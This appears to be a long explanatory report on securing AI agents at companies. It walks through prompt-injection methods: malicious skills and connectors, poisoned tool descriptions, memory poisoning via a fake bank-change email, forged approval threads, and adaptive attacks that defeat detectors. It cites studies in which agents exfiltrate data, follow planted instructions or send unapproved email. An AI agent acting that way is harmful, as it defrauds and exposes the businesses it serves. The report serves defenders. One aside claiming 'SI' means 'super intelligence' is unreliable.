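Guidance on AI agent identity and authorization from the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues). Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a later post based on public comments, NIST described many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity management for decades.

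*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October and sets out the principles that NIST wants such systems to meet. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

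NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre that runs the project, still lists it as soliciting comments and speaks of a draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.)

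Companies can already use NIST's (2026) final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which were published in September and are not limited to agents. Composio's customers had to find out during a breach who could revoke their tokens. A buyer can ask a vendor about this in advance, as well as where it stores tokens and how long they last.

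## Compromised tools, poisoned memory and trust between agents

The example company's narrower permissions protect it only if its connectors work as described. For example, the mail connector must send each reply only to the address on file. Someone outside the company probably wrote the connector and can change it in the next update. Attackers can also leave false information in the agent's memory, or pass it on through another agent that the company trusts. The harm may then come weeks after the malicious message, or without any malicious message.

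### Skills and tool descriptions

An agent picks its tools by reading their descriptions, so whoever writes a description can influence the choice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

A skill gives its author even more influence. It is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular job, such as making slides. The agent starts with only the skill's name and a short description, and reads the full instructions when they seem relevant to a task. People share skills through online marketplaces, and few users read them closely before installing them.

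A filter can search an email for commands, because most emails contain few. A skill consists of commands, so a filter has to distinguish the harmful ones from the rest. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a presentation skill whose design tips include an instruction to back up every edited file to an outside server. This instruction is sensible if the company uses that server, but at any other company it would result in data theft.

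The researchers tested agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 202 pairings of a planted instruction with a task, using 23 skills. Some instructions were harmful in any setting, such as encrypting the user's files and sending the password to the attacker. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried these out in 8.5% of runs and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in 68.3%. Other instructions, like the backup, were harmful only in some settings. When no rule covered them, agents followed them in 41% to 79% of cases, depending on the model. It is debatable whether an agent that did so had failed, since it had not been told that the server was off limits.

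A written rule against the action cut the rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, averaged over three models. But if the attacker had also altered the skill's short description, the rate was 43.7% even with the rule. Moving the harmful step into a script also helped the attacker, often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

Schmotz and colleagues also had language models screen skills before installation. The models approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and caught most of the altered ones. However, most models were poor at applying company policy, and rejected an altered skill even when the policy expressly allowed the action.

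### The connector that copied every email

The best-documented malicious connector worked without manipulating the model. Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, offered an MCP server on GitHub but had not published one on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a developer uploaded a copy to npm under the name postmark-mcp on 15 September 2025. Version 1.0.16 followed two days later with one added line, which put the developer's address in the hidden-copy (BCC) field of every outgoing email. The connector still sent each email an agent requested and returned an accurate confirmation that it had been sent.

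The number of victims is unknown, and neither Postmark nor Koi, the security firm that found the extra line, names any. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth of them were in active use. The Hacker News puts total downloads at 1,643, and some of those may have been automated or one-off trials. Postmark says the attacker built trust over 15 versions before adding the line, but according to the dates in The Hacker News, the attacker had only two days to do so.

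OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, appeared nine days after the malicious version. The developer deleted the package from npm, but Koi points out that this did not affect copies already installed.

A similar connector could bypass the example company's rule that the agent may reply only to contacts on file. If the orchestration layer checks the recipient before passing the message to the connector, the connector can still add a second recipient. The company would have to enforce the rule at its mail provider, which handles the message after the connector does.

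### Whether a poisoned tool keeps working

A malicious tool description may lose influence as a task goes on and the model's context fills with other text. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent a search tool and a malicious tool that posed as a translator. Its description included an instruction to call it whenever a certain garbled string appeared, and the researchers planted that string at different points in a 20-round task. The attack failed from the start with a small Qwen model, and with a larger one its success rate soon fell to nearly zero.

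The paper calls an attack ε-persistent if, in every round *t* in which the trigger is present, the agent chooses the malicious tool with a probability of at least ε:

P(*a*ₜ = *T*ₘ | *C*ₜ) ≥ ε

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's tool call, *T*ₘ is the malicious tool and *C*ₜ is the context in that round. The definition covers every round because the attacker usually can't control when the trigger appears.

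Zhou and colleagues suspected that the agent was losing track of the garbled string as the context grew. When they inserted a few words about the string into the small Qwen model's reasoning, ε rose from 0 to about 0.9. Their attack, SEAL, searches for a string that makes the model write such words itself. It finds one string for each of many sample contexts, then combines these into one that works across all of them. The attacker must know the general kind of task and the tools involved, but doesn't need access to the victim's model.

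The researchers compared the two methods in seven scenarios, including maps and film recommendations. They counted a run as a success once the agent called the malicious tool, so the results don't measure any damage that followed. For the small Qwen model, the percentages they report work out to 4 successes in 52 runs with the simple method and 39 with SEAL. For a small Llama model, the simple method succeeded in 38 of 52 runs and SEAL in 47. A company therefore can't count on a poisoned description losing its effect in a long task. Zhou and colleagues report that strings developed on the small models also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

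They also had GPT-4o inspect the tool descriptions. It caught several cruder attacks but none of SEAL's, probably because a tool that repairs garbled text sounds useful.

### Approving tools and fixing their versions

The agencies recommend restricting agents to approved versions of approved tools, and checking those versions regularly. A company that had approved version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp and blocked automatic updates would not have received the extra line. It would also have missed any security fixes, so someone has to review each update before the company installs it.

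Locking a connector to one version works less well when it runs on its vendor's servers, because the vendor can change the code without the customer installing anything. The customer can save a copy of the connector's description and stop using the connector if the description changes, but this check misses code changes that leave the description the same.

Signed releases help protect against impostors. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and the customer's software refuses any release without a valid signature. A company that required Postmark's signature would have rejected postmark-mcp from the first version. The check fails if the approved publisher turns dishonest or a thief steals the key.

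The agencies also recommend a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. The company can use the list to check whether it has a component known to be malicious, but not to detect one that nobody has exposed yet.

Schmotz and colleagues advise treating every skill as untrusted and giving it only the permissions its job requires. A slide-making skill without network access can't upload the slides anywhere. Limiting permissions helps less with a mail connector, because it has to be able to send mail.

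### A false note that outlasts its session

An agent normally starts each session with a fresh context. To carry information over, memory software saves notes at the end of a session and adds the relevant ones to the context of later sessions. Suppose a thief emails the purchasing team to say that the kit supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has confirmed the new account by phone.

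1. The agent reads the email. It can't edit bank details, so it leaves the message for a colleague.
2. The session ends, and the memory software condenses the email into a note: "This supplier's new account is verified."
3. Three weeks later, an employee who is about to update the supplier's record asks the agent whether the new account is in order.
4. The memory software retrieves the note, and the agent answers that the account has been verified.

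The second step causes the harm, because the summary presents a stranger's claim as fact and leaves out who made it. The thief doesn't have to write again, and the note remains even if the email is deleted. The company's narrower permissions don't prevent this fraud either, because an employee makes the change.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted text affects later sessions. In their main test, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each 3 to 35 sessions long. They added malicious text to a single tool result in the first session, so it could reach later sessions only through memory. They ran the test with five memory systems, first with ordinary malicious text and then with text that another model had improved by trial and error. A separate test mixed all four kinds of task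 and began with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory.

The table shows the share of sequences in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session.

| Memory system | What it stores | Ordinary text | Improved text | Mixed tasks, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and their relations | 25% | 30% | 13% |
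| Letta | Layers of memory, some always in the context | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | Linked facts and records of past sessions | 39% | 67% | 45% |

Planted text affects a later task when the memory software retrieves it and the agent acts on it. For A-MEM with ordinary text, the software retrieved it in 90% of later tasks and the agent acted on it in 23% of those, so about 21% of later tasks were affected. Graphiti stored the text in 98% of sequences but retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks, so a system that saves almost everything can still be one of the safer ones.

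A long history weakened the attack because the planted text had to compete with many other notes. The attacker then succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Tests that ignore this competition can exaggerate the danger. Similarly, the 2026 paper *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* attributes an earlier attack's reported success rate of over 70% on most datasets largely to idealised conditions. Even a low success rate matters, though, because a false note about a bank account can do harm if it works once.

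Such a note about the kit supplier's account is also likely to come up at the wrong moment, when someone asks about that account. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used documents to plant false memories meant to make agents take harmful actions. Across six models, the whole attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request concerned the same subject, and in 0% to 5% when it did not.

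Planted notes can also multiply, because when the agent acts on one, the memory software may save a new note about what the agent did. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such notes can make the attacker's instruction look like an established requirement.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on how it saves and loads memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found the agent Hermes much more vulnerable than OpenClaw. Hermes has looser rules about what to save and adds its saved notes to every new session, whereas OpenClaw loads notes only when the model searches for them.

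### Recording where a memory came from

The memory software can store the sender, the date, the original message and whether anyone has confirmed the claim with each note. The agent would then read that someone emailing from an unknown address claimed the supplier has a new account. If the email turns out to be false, staff can find every note that came from it.

Conventional software has to fill in these fields, because a model that has read the thief's email might record the finance department as the source. When the software merges notes, it should label the result with the least trusted of their sources. The same rule should apply to notes about the agent's own actions, or a copy of the false claim will appear to come from the company. Some system designs similarly track the origin of data within a single task.

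An origin label doesn't help much if the thief has taken over the real supplier's mailbox, because the label will correctly name the supplier. The model may also ignore the label. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a simpler defence, a prompt that told assistants not to save memories from outside documents. In one test, their best version of this prompt cut the share of attacks that planted a memory in Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but an attack revised to beat the prompt succeeded 64.6% of the time. Neither attack planted a memory in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

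It is safest to keep bank details and approvals out of the agent's memory. The agent can look up the account in the supplier master record each time, which takes little extra work.

### What one agent accepts from another

Memory poisoning can also start with another agent. *MemPoison* (2026) found that planted memories changed agents' answers more often when they came through another agent or a tool result than when they came from user input.

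The example company's agent might deal with a supplier's agent that quotes prices, stock and delivery dates, and with a haulier's agent that reports where the lorry is. Those agents are the natural sources for that information, though they may be wrong or dishonest. But the company's agent should rely only on the company's own records to confirm that its dock staff have counted the goods or that its finance director has approved an exception.

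An unchecked claim can look more reliable each time an agent passes it on. Suppose the company splits the work among several agents, and the haulier's agent reports that it has delivered 500 kits. The booking agent marks the delivery as complete, and the purchasing agent tells the payment agent that the company has received the goods. The payment agent now has a statement from inside the company, although nobody has counted the kits. This can happen if each agent shortens the message and leaves out its source, even if none of them lies.

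In an experiment, Unit 42 researchers gained access to other agents in this way. They built an investment assistant in which one agent talked to customers and passed work to two others, one for news and one for share trading. A customer could reach only the first agent. The researchers asked it to forward a request, and got the other two to reveal their instructions and the details of their tools. They also got the news agent to access a private web server on the internal network, which the customer could not reach directly. The attacks worked in two software frameworks, but Unit 42 gave no success rate.

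An attack could also spread from one agent to others. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker compromises a support agent's scheduling component, which the organisation had added without a thorough review. Because the organisation had not properly separated its agents, the attacker could then take data and manipulate payments through the billing and refund agents. At the example company, a compromised dock-booking tool could open a similar route to the payment agent.

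Few studies have measured how attacks spread between agents. *MemPoison* compared the ways a false memory can enter an agent, but did not follow a claim through a chain of agents at different companies. The closest thing to a field test is the Wall Street Journal's vending trial, in which one agent passed forged board papers to its supervising agent, which accepted them. The journalists had permission to test the agents this way. The postmark-mcp package was a real attack, but it copied mail through ordinary code and did not spread from agent to agent.

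### Authenticated messages and their limits

The agencies recommend that agents authenticate every message through mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. This prevents an outsider from posing as the haulier's agent or altering its messages in transit.

This proof covers only one connection. When the booking agent passes on the haulier's report, the payment agent can confirm that the message came from the booking agent, but not where the report originated. A digital signature on the original report would solve this, as long as each agent forwards the signed report, not just a summary.

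Authentication also can't show that a message is true or safe to act on. If an attacker has manipulated the supplier's agent, that agent will send a false notice over a secure connection with a valid signature. The company can reduce the risk by limiting what each agent may send. For example, it could let the haulier's agent submit only an order number, an arrival time and a status from a short list, which leaves no room for hidden instructions. The agent could still report a delivery that never happened, so the payment software should wait for the dock staff's count before paying.

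The agencies suggest requiring approval from more than one agent for actions with moderate stakes. This works best when the agents check different evidence, because two agents that read the same false notice may both approve the action. They also recommend separating agents by function and controlling what passes between them. If the dock-booking tool has no connection to the payment agent, an attacker who compromises the tool can't send that agent commands directly. But the payment agent still needs messages about when goods arrive, and an attacker can put false claims in them.

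## Training and filtering against injected instructions

Narrow permissions and labelled memories limit the damage after an agent obeys a planted instruction, but developers also try to stop it from obeying. They train the model to give less weight to instructions from outside, and they add detectors that search incoming text for injections before the model reads it. Both methods stop many crude attacks but do much worse against attackers who revise their messages to get past them, so an agent's test results can depend heavily on which kind of attack the test uses.

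### Training a model to rank instructions

The orchestration layer marks the source of each part of the context. In a typical ranking, the company's standing instructions come first, then the employee's request, then whatever the tools return, including emails and web pages. These marks do little until the model learns to respect them, which developers teach through examples:

1. The developer takes an ordinary task, such as summarising a supplier's email, and plants an instruction in the email.
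2. The developer collects a good answer, which completes the summary and ignores the planted instruction, and a bad answer, which obeys it.
3. Training adjusts the model so that good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely.
4. The developer adds tasks in which the model should follow outside text, such as a request to carry out the steps in an attached checklist. Without these, the model might learn to ignore useful instructions too.

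The trained model can compare an email with what the employee asked for because both are in its context. But the ranking is learned and no software enforces it, so an unusual message can still override it. The rank also depends on how a text arrived, not on whether its author had the right to send it. A real approval from the finance director and a forged one both get the lowest rank because they arrive by email.

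Training a model to resist injections can make it worse at judging what it may do. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with Meta SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections. They wrote 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the reader's assistant already had authority to reply or merely said that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have replied to either email. Ordinary Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others, while SecAlign replied to 88.2% and 85.1%.

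The researchers suggest that SecAlign learned to ignore certain patterns of wording, which these emails didn't contain, or that it was trained for a simpler situation. In another test, with 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything. But when the researchers asked the models to warn about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign 54.6%. These results come from one pair of models, so other developers' training may not have the same side effects.

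### Detectors that classify incoming text

A detector is usually a small language model that sorts text into categories. Its developer trains it on known injections and harmless text, and it gives each new message a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, other software blocks the message, sends it to a person or removes the suspicious part. A company can add a detector without changing the agent's main model, and can use the same detector with several agents.

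Most detectors examine only the message, which is a serious limitation because whether a sentence is an attack can depend on the user's request. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that says to send a completed report to a certain address. The agent should send the report if the user asked it to follow the document's instructions, but should treat the sentence as part of the content if the user asked for a summary.

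Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on their paired emails. They measured how often each detector scored a randomly chosen email that claimed authority higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by leaving out the vocabulary that such detectors learn to recognise. A careful thief writing to a purchasing team would also claim authority while avoiding that vocabulary.

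A small detector may also miss an instruction written in a language or encoding that the agent's larger model can process. If the detector checks each message separately, an attacker can split an instruction between two emails that look harmless on their own.

### How AgentDojo measures resistance

Researchers often compare defences using AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the set of simulated tasks that Lee and colleagues used to study concealed actions. Its four settings are an office with email, calendar and files; a messaging service; a travel agency; and a bank.

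Each test case combines a user task with an injected task. In an office test case, a user might ask how many appointments they have today, while a planted message contains an instruction to send a security code to the attacker. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, then checks the simulated mailbox, calendar or bank account to see what happened, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

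The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injected tasks. Pairing every user task with every injected task in the same setting gives:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

Later versions have more injected tasks in the office setting, which brings the total to 949. The main results are three percentages:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
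- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without carrying out any part of the attack.
- The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the other two measures. A model can also look resistant because it can't do the injected task. AgentDojo can check for this by running the injected task as if the user had asked for it, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

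In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models with a message saying that the agent had to do the attacker's task before the user's. The attacker could not revise the message, and the researchers added no safeguards beyond any built into the models. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases when the message correctly named both the user and the model, but in only 23.2% when it named the wrong user. Success also varied by setting, reaching 92% in a messaging service where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read.

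More capable models were often easier to attack at that time, because weaker ones failed to complete the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions. One injected task never succeeded against GPT-4o. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker, and the agent often did only one of the two.

The researchers then added defences to GPT-4o. The most effective defence made the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted text, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. A detector also stopped attacks, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer user tasks.

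### Newer models and rewritten attacks

Some newer models resist the original AgentDojo attacks almost completely. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues paired each of the 40 office tasks with one randomly chosen injected task and gave the pairs to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. With no added defence, Luna resisted all 40 attacks and completed all 40 user tasks. They chose it partly because it did so well on these cases, so other current models may do worse.

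They then had a language model rewrite the 40 cases. Each new injection took effect only under a stated condition, concerned the same subject as the user's task, and changed the content of an action the agent was already going to take instead of adding a new one. At the example company, such an injection might change the account number in a payment the agent was about to queue, so there would be no unexpected tool call to notice.

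Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded against Luna. The attacker had one message per case and did not revise it after failures. A small detector cut the number to three, but the agent then completed only 40% of the user tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected text, three attacks also succeeded, but the agent completed 90% of the tasks. With CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the agent's planning, one attack succeeded and the agent completed 27.5% of the tasks. With only 40 attacks, chance could explain much of the difference in attack success, but it is much less likely to explain the gap between 40% and 90% of tasks completed.

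A large test can still miss whole kinds of attack. The same researchers classified attacks by nine properties with two options each, such as whether the text is visible or hidden. There are 144 possible pairs of options from different properties, and 19 of these pairs appeared in none of the nine test sets the researchers examined.

Long tasks give a determined attacker more chances to steer the agent. In *ECLIPSE*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 120 malicious tasks, nearly all requiring at least five tool calls. Their attacker was the agent's own user and also controlled the tools' descriptions and results. Such an attacker is more like a dishonest employee with a compromised connector than a stranger who writes to the purchasing team.

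The table compares a crude malicious instruction that was never revised with the researchers' method, which disguises the harmful steps as parts of an ordinary workflow. An attacker using the researchers' method could query the agent repeatedly while preparing the attack. The filter was another language model that monitored for unsafe behaviour.

| Model | Crude instruction, no filter | Disguised workflow, no filter | Disguised workflow, with filter |
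|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 95.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.8% | 85.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.5% | 93.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 77.5% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 almost always resisted the crude instruction but usually followed the disguised one. A buyer who saw only the results for the crude instruction would badly underestimate the risk. Developers also publish injection results for their own models in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a release. To interpret those results, a buyer needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could revise the message, and which filters were running.

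### Attackers who study the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or revises to defeat a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten of the defences dealt with prompt injection and two with jailbreaking.

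The automated attacks worked as a loop. A language model proposed candidate messages, the researchers ran them against the defended system, and a scoring program measured how close each one came to the goal. The next round built on the best candidates. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score after each try. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

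| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text and tells the model to ignore instructions in it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
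| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against SecAlign. The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks and models, and the attackers' goals differed in seriousness. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase.

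Many of the successful messages presented the harmful step as a company procedure that the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much, because the harmful step appears to be part of fulfilling that request. These messages are also hard to detect, since real companies send messages about required procedures all the time.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. Only one participant had to succeed for a scenario to count, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant could break every defence.

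A thief who writes to the example company would have less information, because the company's detector wouldn't show them its confidence score. But the thief could practise on their own copy of the product. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using, because they are easy to install and block some opportunistic attacks.

### What a 1% success rate allows

Suppose that each attempt to inject an instruction has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, so the chance of at least one success is:

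1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The attacker therefore has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. It takes only 69 attempts to reach an even chance.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same. Copies of one email sent to one agent may not be independent. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models at temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely next token. At that setting, an email that fails once will probably fail every time, so sending 500 copies is little more likely to succeed than sending one.

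Attempts with different wordings are closer to independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than the formula predicts. In tests by Jain and colleagues, attackers did much better when they could see their earlier attempts. A company can make this harder by limiting how many messages an unknown sender can send the agent, although an attacker can use many addresses.

If 500 companies run similar agents, the attacker can also send one email to each instead of sending all 500 to the same company. No company receives enough messages to notice a pattern, and the attacker needs only one of them to pay. A 1% success rate might look acceptable to each company and still make the fraud profitable.

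### Detecting injections in email

A detector can use more than the wording of one message. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes a detector built around the stages of an attack. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must retrieve the malicious email, the email must get past the defences, the assistant must call a tool, and the call must contain the attacker's chosen address and text.

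The system combines a general text detector with separate predictors for the stages after retrieval. It also applies fixed rules and checks whether an email asks for an action the user didn't request. A formula combines these signals into one risk score.

The training data included about 460,000 emails from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated assistant send a particular message. The contestants could revise their attacks, and the assistant had defences. Only 0.72% of the submissions succeeded completely.

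The researchers mostly report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks detected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The contest had two phases, so the researchers could train predictors on earlier attacks and test them on later ones, which matters because attackers change their methods. The predictor of tool calls scored 0.527 when training and test emails came from a random mixture, but only 0.077 when it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second. The score for the predictor of complete success fell from 0.167 to zero. A vendor that tests its detector on a random sample of old attacks could therefore greatly overstate how well it will work against future ones.

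Hashmi and colleagues found that later stages were easier to predict. Once the assistant had called a tool, their predictor of whether the call used the attacker's address had an F1 score of 0.939 even on the second phase, but a second measure, which ignores how common each outcome is, was only 0.625, where 0.5 is chance. The F1 score was probably high because most of those calls did use the attacker's address. Companies don't need to predict this, because ordinary software can compare the address in the call with a list of approved contacts.

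With the detectors set strictly to keep false alarms low, the complete system had a mean F1 of 0.406 across five test sets, compared with 0.216 for the best of five published detectors. At this setting, the system raised false alarms on about 2% of harmless texts chosen because they contain suspicious-looking words such as "ignore", but it caught only 2.33% of the attacks in a collection from NVIDIA. A looser version caught all of those attacks and raised false alarms on 27.73% of the harmless texts. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that received no special training for the task, caught 75.16% of the NVIDIA attacks with 1.47% false alarms. The main advantage of the researchers' system is that it is cheap and can run on a company's own computers.

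A simpler version of the text detector, trained without harmless texts that resemble attacks, flagged 65.2% of such texts. Adding them to the training data cut this to 0.6%. A purchasing team would want a detector trained on its own kind of mail, which is full of urgent requests, changed dates and instructions about payment.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector can have excellent test results and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is malicious, and that the detector catches 99% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is:

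(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

Of a million messages, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so about 1% of its alarms are correct.

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody has a reliable count of injections in business email. If attacks are rarer, an even smaller share of the alarms will be correct. The calculation also assumes that the detector performs as well on the company's mail as it did in testing, but it will miss more attacks if attackers have adapted to it.

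Whether this is a problem depends on the volume of mail and on what happens after an alarm. If the example company's purchasing team receives 200 messages a day, it will get about two false alarms a day and one real attack every 50 days. Someone could check two messages a day, but after roughly a hundred false alarms in a row, that person may release the real attack without reading it properly. A mail provider with a hundred million messages a day would have a million false alarms, too many for any staff to check.

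The detector would have to flag only about 0.01% of harmless messages, a hundredth of the rate in this example, for half of its alarms to be correct. A company can also make false alarms less disruptive by letting the agent summarise a flagged message but not send mail or change records until someone has checked the message. A false alarm would then delay a reply rather than hide a supplier's message.

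### Whether injection can be fully cured

David C's argument that injection may never be fully mitigated rests on how language models process text, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reach a similar conclusion by another route, and their argument would apply even to a model that could separate the two perfectly. It has three premises:

- A useful agent must act on some claims that arrive from outside, such as an email saying that a manager has approved a refund.
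- The agent can't verify all of these claims when it has to decide.
- An attacker can make a false claim that looks the same to the agent as a true one.

Suppose the example company's agent receives an email saying that the head of purchasing has agreed to an early delivery. In one case she has agreed, and in the other a thief made it up. If everything the agent can see and check is identical, it must treat the two cases alike. Let *p* be the probability that it acts. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*:

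*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

A cautious agent may refuse requests from honest suppliers, while a trusting one may follow instructions from thieves. At least one of these errors must have a probability of one half or more. The proof isn't specific to language models, so a clerk with the same information would face the same choice.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the proof applies only if two such indistinguishable cases exist, and that it doesn't show they exist in every deployment. A trusted check that reveals whether the action is appropriate removes the dilemma. The "always" in the paper's title is therefore a prediction that highly autonomous agents will keep encountering claims they can't check.

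The researchers' experiments show how easily a current model can accept such claims. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an inbox, a tool for sending email and a user who asked it only to read or summarise messages. The original emails with a false claim of authority led it to send an email in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). Another copy of the model then acted as the attacker. It had the assistant's standing instructions and could write up to 45 emails per scenario, in three series of up to 15, with feedback after each failure. With no separate detector in place, its attacks succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

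Persistence explains only part of this jump, because the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission, and quote it further down the thread. The assistant then treated the forged message as the user's own words. When the researchers sent the best emails unchanged to other models, the emails succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

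In these figures, an attack counted as a success as soon as the assistant sent any email, even a harmless acknowledgement, so they don't measure theft. The standing instructions also told the assistant to act on its own when appropriate and not to ask the user first. A company could use ordinary software to check a quoted message against the mail system's record of what the head of purchasing really sent. The forged quotation and a real one would then no longer look the same, so the proof would not apply to them.

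The same paper contains evidence that newer models and clearer instructions help. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a task it was allowed to do and to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. No attacker was trying to manipulate the assistant, and each scenario was a single test. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

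Assistants also complied with fewer unauthorized requests after handling legitimate ones. In 300 other scenarios, the user let the assistant handle certain kinds of request from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases with no earlier requests, and in 7.0% after it had handled some that were allowed. The improvement was smaller for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%, and for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%.

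Researchers at the large developers don't dispute that current defences are weak. *The Attacker Moves Second*, co-written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, says that tougher testing should make reliable defences more likely. Better training and detectors could stop far more of the attacks that models now fall for. But they can't confirm that a supplier has changed banks if the only evidence is an email that a thief could have written, so someone has to call the supplier.

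## System designs that limit what injected instructions can do

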